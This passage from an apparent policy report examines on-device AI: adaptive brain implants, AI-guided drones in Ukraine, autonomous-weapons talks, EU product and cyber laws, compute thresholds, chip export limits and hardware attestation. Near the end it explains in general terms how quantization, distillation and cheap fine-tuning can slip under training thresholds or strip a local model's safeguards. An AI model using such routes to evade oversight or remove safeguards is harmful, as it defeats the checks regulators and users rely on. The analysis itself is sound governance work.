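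In February 2025 US regulators approved a Medtronic brain stimulator that adjusts itself to treat Parkinson's disease. It uses a simple rule rather than a neural network. The implant measures the strength of a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms and raises or lowers the current when that strength crosses a threshold. Depending on the mode, the change takes a fraction of a second or several minutes.

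A clinician sets the thresholds and chooses a minimum and maximum current to suit the patient. The patient can use a handheld controller to return to constant stimulation or turn the device off. The implant stores ten-minute averages of the brain signal and the current for up to 60 days, so a clinician can see, for example, that the current rose every afternoon, but can't reconstruct any individual decision the device made.

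In a trial published in 2025, Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues tested this system in 68 patients who were already stable on constant stimulation. The trial's target was based on how many hours a day patients could move well, without troublesome involuntary movements. In the slower mode 91% of patients met the target, compared with 79% in the faster mode. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, which can influence what they report. In a blinded trial by Carina Oehrn and colleagues (2024), patients spent half as much time with their most bothersome symptom, but the trial had only four participants.

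A neural network could choose among many more settings, which makes limits both more useful and harder to write. In the simulated-brain tests by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, one conventional network learned to stop stimulating and another kept the pulses at full strength. With a clinician's limits in place, such a network would treat the patient poorly but keep the current at a level the clinician had judged safe. Nguyen and colleagues' controller, however, adjusts the strength, width and frequency of the pulses together. The charge delivered per second is proportional to the product of all three, so doubling each one delivers eight times as much. Each setting could stay within its own limit while the combination exceeded anything the clinician had tried, so the charge per second needs a limit too.

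### Drones that lose their radio link

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam the radio links that carry a drone's video to the pilot and the pilot's commands back. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while a neural network on board recognises objects and steers the last stretch. The network must find the target in each new frame and keep the drone pointed at it. The pilot has chosen the target and can call off the attack until the link fails, after which nobody can.

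A pilot with a working link has ample time to change their mind after the device recognises a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, puts the average range of on-board target recognition in combat at about 1 kilometre. Flying that distance at 30 metres per second takes 33 seconds, which is also long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk up to the vehicle.

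Commanders assign the drone's mission, the pilot picks the target, and the software company determines what the network can recognise. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Each retraining can change what the drone recognises, so earlier test results may no longer hold. The explosion normally destroys any data stored on board, so the only record left is the video the pilot received before the link failed and any footage from other drones.

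These systems have spread quickly. Stepanenko was still sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front, according to a Ukrainian official in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), and the cheapest version of one guidance module cost $150. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted there says new Russian strike drones also use on-board AI to recognise targets.

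A drone can use recognition to follow a vehicle the pilot selected, in which case a person has approved the strike. It can also use recognition to select a vehicle itself after losing contact, in which case people have only set limits beforehand. Both uses can probably run on the same chip and camera, so an outsider would struggle to tell the two kinds of drone apart.

### Do on-board models make strikes more accurate?

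Supporters argue that on-board guidance is necessary under jamming and wastes fewer weapons. CSIS reports that it raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a task that took eight or nine drones can take one or two. A drone without such guidance may crash and explode somewhere nobody chose if it loses its link. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

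The figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from a trial. They measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was the right one. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, since forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". Some systems that manufacturers rushed to the front early in the war proved ineffective, and the head of one company that makes the modules told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks. The evidence therefore gives some support to on-board steering towards a target that a person chose, but almost none to the claim that software chooses targets better than people do.

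Opponents object most strongly to weapons that select people as targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations of the law, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. A network trained to detect soldiers may detect a surrendering one just as easily. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants to ban weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

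Governments that oppose new law reply that control need not be continuous. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey states that human judgement doesn't require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. This is a fair point, since nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it. But the person who fires a shell chooses where and roughly when it lands, whereas a weapon that searches for its own target leaves both open. The disagreement is largely about how much of that choice people can leave to the weapon before a human decision to attack becomes meaningless.

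### What governments agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. All 128 member states must agree before anything is adopted. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

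On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to develop rules within two years, but did not decide whether to make them legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where one country couldn't block the rest. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

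GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), an earlier experts' draft of possible rules, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's description. It would have governments limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission settings, and it would need a way to be deactivated in time "and/or" a built-in way to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" is a weakness because it would allow a weapon with only a remote off switch, which is useless when the radio is jammed.

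### Which limits have evidence behind them?

The evidence from cars comes from crash investigations, not trials. In 2016 and 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. After the first crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla had not done so by the second.

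The risk that an AI-guided weapon will target civilians depends on where it is used. Suppose a network correctly identifies 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On a road where 95% of the traffic is military, about 0.3% of the vehicles it identifies as military are actually civilian. That share rises to half on a road far behind the front where only 5% of the traffic is military. The network is much more dangerous there, even though its test score is the same. These figures are illustrative, but The Strategist describes AI-guided drones striking supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front, where civilian traffic is likely to be heavier.

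The longer a weapon searches, the more the scene can change after a person last checked it. The convention's 1996 rules on mines scattered from a distance offer a precedent for time limits that engineers can test. At most 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A small drone's battery already limits it to minutes or hours, so a time limit would matter more for the naval drones that Ukrainian planners envisage lying in wait at sea.

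ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The restriction was dropped from the draft before August 2026, and ICRC asked for it to be restored. The reasoning is sound, but the restriction only works if the network can recognise tanks reliably, and public evidence that it can is weak. The Ukrainian official told The Strategist that Ukraine's system for analysing battlefield video detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, but did not give a false-alarm rate. Shin's tests also showed that a result from one chip may not hold on another.

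**A safe default** has the best evidence of the four limits, at least in cars and implants. Automatic braking prevents crashes, and a stimulator can return to the constant stimulation that doctors have used for decades. But developers can choose the wrong default. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then followed its rule for pulling over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled its fleet to change the rule.

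Breaking off the attack when the link fails would be the safe default for a drone, but it would let the enemy stop every attack by jamming, which is the problem on-board guidance was built to solve. Car manufacturers can accept a cautious default because a car that stops unnecessarily delays its passengers by only a few minutes. An army under fire has a strong reason to let the drone continue its attack, and the governments now drafting rules have not agreed on whether to forbid this.

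## How do laws and chip controls deal with models on devices?

Product laws cover a model on a device because they regulate the companies that sell the device, wherever the computing happens. They require makers to build in logs, stop controls and ways to install updates. They do much less to ensure that anyone reads the logs or installs the updates when the device is offline. Controls on computing power barely affect phones and sensors, because they apply to large training runs and powerful chips.

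### Which devices the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as biometric identification, hiring and access to essential services. They also include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. A phone's writing assistant is normally not high-risk.

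The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law passed in July, postponed the high-risk duties from the general start date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards were late. Makers can keep selling new units of a device already on sale by the relevant date without meeting the duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives them a reason to keep an old neural network instead of replacing it with a better one.

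The July law also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. AI that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. On a hospital monitor, for example, a network that controls when the alarm sounds would count as a safety component, but voice control for the screen brightness probably wouldn't.

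Cars and drones are largely outside these rules, because the Act leaves them to vehicle and aviation law. The July law treats machinery, including factory robots, the same way, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, including the autonomous weapons in the previous section.

### Logs, stop buttons and monitoring without a connection

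*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log can stay on the device. It must capture events that help identify risks, but it need not record every decision. If an implant adjusted itself once a second and used 16 bytes per entry, a complete log would grow by 1.4 megabytes a day, more than the flash memory of the microcontroller described earlier. A log of alarms, changed settings and unusual readings would be far smaller.

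The European Commission's *Article 26* requires "deployers", such as a hospital that uses a diagnostic device, to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 19*, as reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal, places a similar duty on makers. Both duties cover only logs under the hospital's or company's control. If an implant stored 60 days of data, as Medtronic's stimulator does, someone would have to copy its log at least every 60 days.

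The rules on keeping logs have a gap for devices that people use at home. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes a definition of a deployer that leaves out anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The maker arguably doesn't control a log on a device that never connects to a network, and if so, nobody has a duty to keep it.

Human oversight is easier to provide offline. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to let people monitor a high-risk system, override its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A physical button needs no network, and the Act doesn't require a remote switch. The maker has to work out what the safe state is, and a mistake about this was behind the Cruise taxi accident. A deployer who suspects that a system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities.

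The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the maker to actively collect data on how the system performs after the sale. The data can come from deployers or other sources, so a maker could rely on service visits and returned devices instead of telemetry. The Act doesn't specify how much data is enough. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

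Downloadable models face few of these duties, but the July law added a ban that can apply to them. It prohibits selling AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. When users get around the safeguards, the maker must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the model, and the law gives open-source releases as an example. A developer who can't recall copies would therefore have to do less than one who runs the model on its own servers.

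### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Makers must be able to fix security flaws through updates. Where suitable, the updates must install automatically unless the user turns this off. The text reprinted by Springlex sets a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. If a phone can't run the newest operating system, its maker should keep fixing the latest version the phone can run.

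Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. Reporting also covers older products, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says it continues after support ends, although the duty to fix flaws does not.

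The law covers flaws that an attacker can exploit. That probably includes a trick that makes an assistant leak private messages, but not a compressed model that refuses fewer harmful requests or a camera that misses people in snow. The maker can replace such a model through the same update system, but this law doesn't require it to. On an offline device, someone still has to install updates by hand.

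### Planned changes to medical devices and cars

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another application. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three things:

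1. A list of the planned changes, including whether they will install automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
2. A protocol for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how they might interact.

The tests in the plan can miss small losses of accuracy. Suppose the maker of an ultrasound scanner plans to compress its network further and check it on scans from 500 patients. If 10% of the answers flip, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point loss of accuracy, according to the formula from Kübler and colleagues, but it could easily miss a loss of one or two points. The FDA can also require the maker to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan, but if the device is offline, the maker would first have to find out about the problem.

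The EU applies UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, to all new cars. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process and must check whether each update affects a system the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to get the approval extended before sending the update. The car must reject altered updates. It can start a wireless update only if it has enough power to finish, and if the update fails, it must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

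The regulation also provides for a software identification number that an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port, to check in a garage, without a mobile connection, that the car has the approved version. However, the car itself reports this number, so it is weaker evidence than the cryptographic attestation described earlier. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires cars with automated lane keeping to log when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over.

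### Thresholds on training

Some laws apply extra duties to models that took a very large amount of arithmetic to train. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys such rules and also lists a US executive order, since revoked, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. None of the thresholds it lists attaches any duty to inference.

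A common estimate of the arithmetic is

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to produce the output and four to work out how the weight should change. A phone model with 4 billion weights, trained on 14 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold. It would still exceed 10²³, which the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. General-purpose models below the EU threshold are subject to lighter duties, such as documentation.

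A model far above the threshold can still be used to make one that runs on a phone. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone can round the weights of a downloaded copy to 4 bits, which shrinks it from 810 GB to about 203 GB. Meta's duties don't change, but Commission guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and rounding uses almost none.

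At 203 GB the model would still be too big for a phone, but a developer could distill it into a smaller one. If the large model generated 1 trillion tokens of text and a model with 4 billion weights trained on them, generating the text would take 8.1 × 10²³ operations, at two per weight for each token, and training would take 2.4 × 10²². Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computing used to generate training data, but the total is still only about a twelfth of the threshold. At 4 bits per weight, the new model would take up 2 GB. It would keep more of the large model's ability on some tasks than on others, and the earlier results suggest that it would lose most on long ones.

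Ansari describes another way around training thresholds, which is to use more computing when the model runs, for example by sampling many answers. Suvarna and colleagues found that small models are poor at picking out their own successful attempts, so on a small device this approach seems to work only when something can check the answers.

### How far a phone lies below the export limits

US export rules restrict chips by speed. Rules issued in October 2023 use a measure called total processing performance:

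total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and some other countries. Lower limits apply to some data-centre chips, but not to chips designed and marketed for other uses. The table applies the formula to the speeds given earlier, assuming 8-bit numbers. It also includes Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robotics module rated at 517 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

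| Chip | Found in | Score | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Orin Nano | Robot | 160 | 30 times lower |
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone | 280 | 17 times lower |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | Phone | 360 | 13 times lower |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor | Large robot | 4,136 | 14% lower |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Desktop computer | 5,280 | 10% higher |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centre | 15,832 | 3.3 times higher |

Phones and small modules are at roughly a tenth of the limit, but the strongest robot module is just under it and a gaming card is above it. Chip speeds have risen quickly, so future robot modules may cross the limit unless the government raises it or makers hold their speed down.

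The score also leaves out memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip generates text. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip designed for sale in China, scores only 2,368 but reads 4,000 GB per second from memory, more than the H100's 3,350. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. That August, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

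### Rules for running a model instead of training it

If training thresholds miss what happens after training, governments could regulate inference directly. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and rates how close each is to use. Relying mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, Ansari judges that 15 already have commercial components in production. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

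These ratings apply to models that providers run on their own servers. Ansari treats local use as a limit on the list's coverage and doesn't rate it separately. The table's middle column gives Ansari's ratings, and the last column applies findings from earlier sections.

| Measure | In a provider's cloud | On a device the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts, account checks, rate limits | In production | Not available, because no provider handles the requests |
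| Output filters and limits on tools | In production | Possible, but the user can remove them |
| Remote off-switch | In production | Not available unless the user accepts one |
| Published capability tests | In production | Valid for the tested file, but not for later copies |
| Attestation of the model that ran | Two to three years away | Needs a protected chip and a connection |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer | Five to ten years away | Harder, because proofs take much more computing than the answer |

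Even in the cloud, a rating of "in production" means only that the component exists. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model. Ansari also considers rules for marketplaces. For local models, these rules would apply to app stores and websites that host model files. The stores and sites could check signatures and remove altered copies. But users could still share files elsewhere, and one large site, Hugging Face, had more than two million models by 2025.

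### Attestation in new chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, proposes controlling chips instead of restricting open weights. It argues that when governments restrict access, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can supervise them, and countries without large data centres lose their best chance of adapting AI to their own needs. The evidence that people turn to these alternatives is indirect. The paper cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools. The smuggling concerns limits on chips and the survey concerns public online tools, so neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights.

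Under the proposal, new AI chips would have a tamper-proof enclosure and a small processor that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. There would be three rules to begin with:

1. The chip signs a record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only in approved copies that the hardware prevents anyone from duplicating.
3. The chip reports regularly that it complies, and loses some of its capability if it misses a report.

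For offline devices, the chip would hold an operating licence that it can check by itself. Someone would renew it when the device next connects, or bring the renewal in person. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. Inspectors could visit where necessary, as they do at nuclear sites. This scheme answers the objection that attestation needs a constant connection, but regulators would know only what the chip had recorded since the last renewal. Like the expiry dates described earlier, the licence depends on a reliable clock and could stop a device that people still need.

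The rules would do little about small models on devices because they apply to large training runs and the most capable models. Removing a small model's safeguards takes very little computing. By the formula above, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights for five passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about three minutes on an RTX 4090 running at a tenth of its rated speed. A rule that recorded only training runs above 10²³ operations would miss this run, which is about eight million times smaller. Catching it would require chips to monitor ordinary use of home computers.

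Privacy is therefore a serious objection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* itself cites warnings that governments could use such chips to watch or shut down legitimate research and business, and that even allied countries might refuse chips with a remote off-switch. It proposes requiring several independent parties to approve any restriction, recording each one in a public log, and letting the rules expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would have to work in countries with weak courts, and someone who runs a model at home to avoid being watched has little reason to trust them.

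Another objection is that protected environments can slow models down and make chips more expensive. The paper reports that most of these environments still run on ordinary processors, while graphics processors were on average 12 times as fast in one set of tests. *TZ-LLM* showed that a protected environment can use an NPU with a modest loss of speed, but only on one test board. The extra circuits would raise prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest chips, including microcontrollers that sell for a few dollars.

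New rules would also not cover chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this with the phase-out of leaded petrol, where governments accepted a transition of several years. A similar transition could work in data centres, which replace their chips often to stay competitive. But cars and factory machines often last more than a decade, and an old phone can keep running a downloaded model for as long as the phone works.

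The paper accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks from models with extreme capabilities. For such models, withholding the weights seems a stronger measure than attestation, which would leave them available to anyone with an older chip. But withholding the weights also denies them to researchers, hospitals and countries that would have used them well, and others may still imitate the model by training on its answers.

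### Are controls on data centres enough?

Supporters of computing controls can reply that devices matter less than they seem to, because running AI on a large scale takes many chips. Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argue that computing power is a good point of control because it is detectable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. The iPhone that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested took 37 seconds per query, so it could answer at most 2,300 a day. Producing 10 million answers a day would take about 4,300 such phones. Renting servers would be far easier, but cloud companies can check who their customers are and notice unusual use.

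This argument is strongest for large models and for agents that work for days. A model with 235 billion weights takes up about 118 GB even at 4 bits, which is too much for a phone or a gaming card. The argument is weaker for mass-produced text, because one person with a gaming computer could run a large spam campaign without a data centre. An RTX 4090 can read the weights of an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits about 250 times a second. If it wrote ten messages at once, each at half that rate, or about 125 tokens a second, it would produce about 109 million tokens a day, enough for 360,000 messages of 300 tokens each.

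Some harms don't require using AI at scale, since a single useful answer could help someone make a weapon. The risk then depends on whether a small model can give that answer, which changes over time. If models on a gaming card still trail the best ones by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch AI estimated in August 2025, a control on data centres delays new abilities from reaching home computers by about a year, and phones by somewhat longer.
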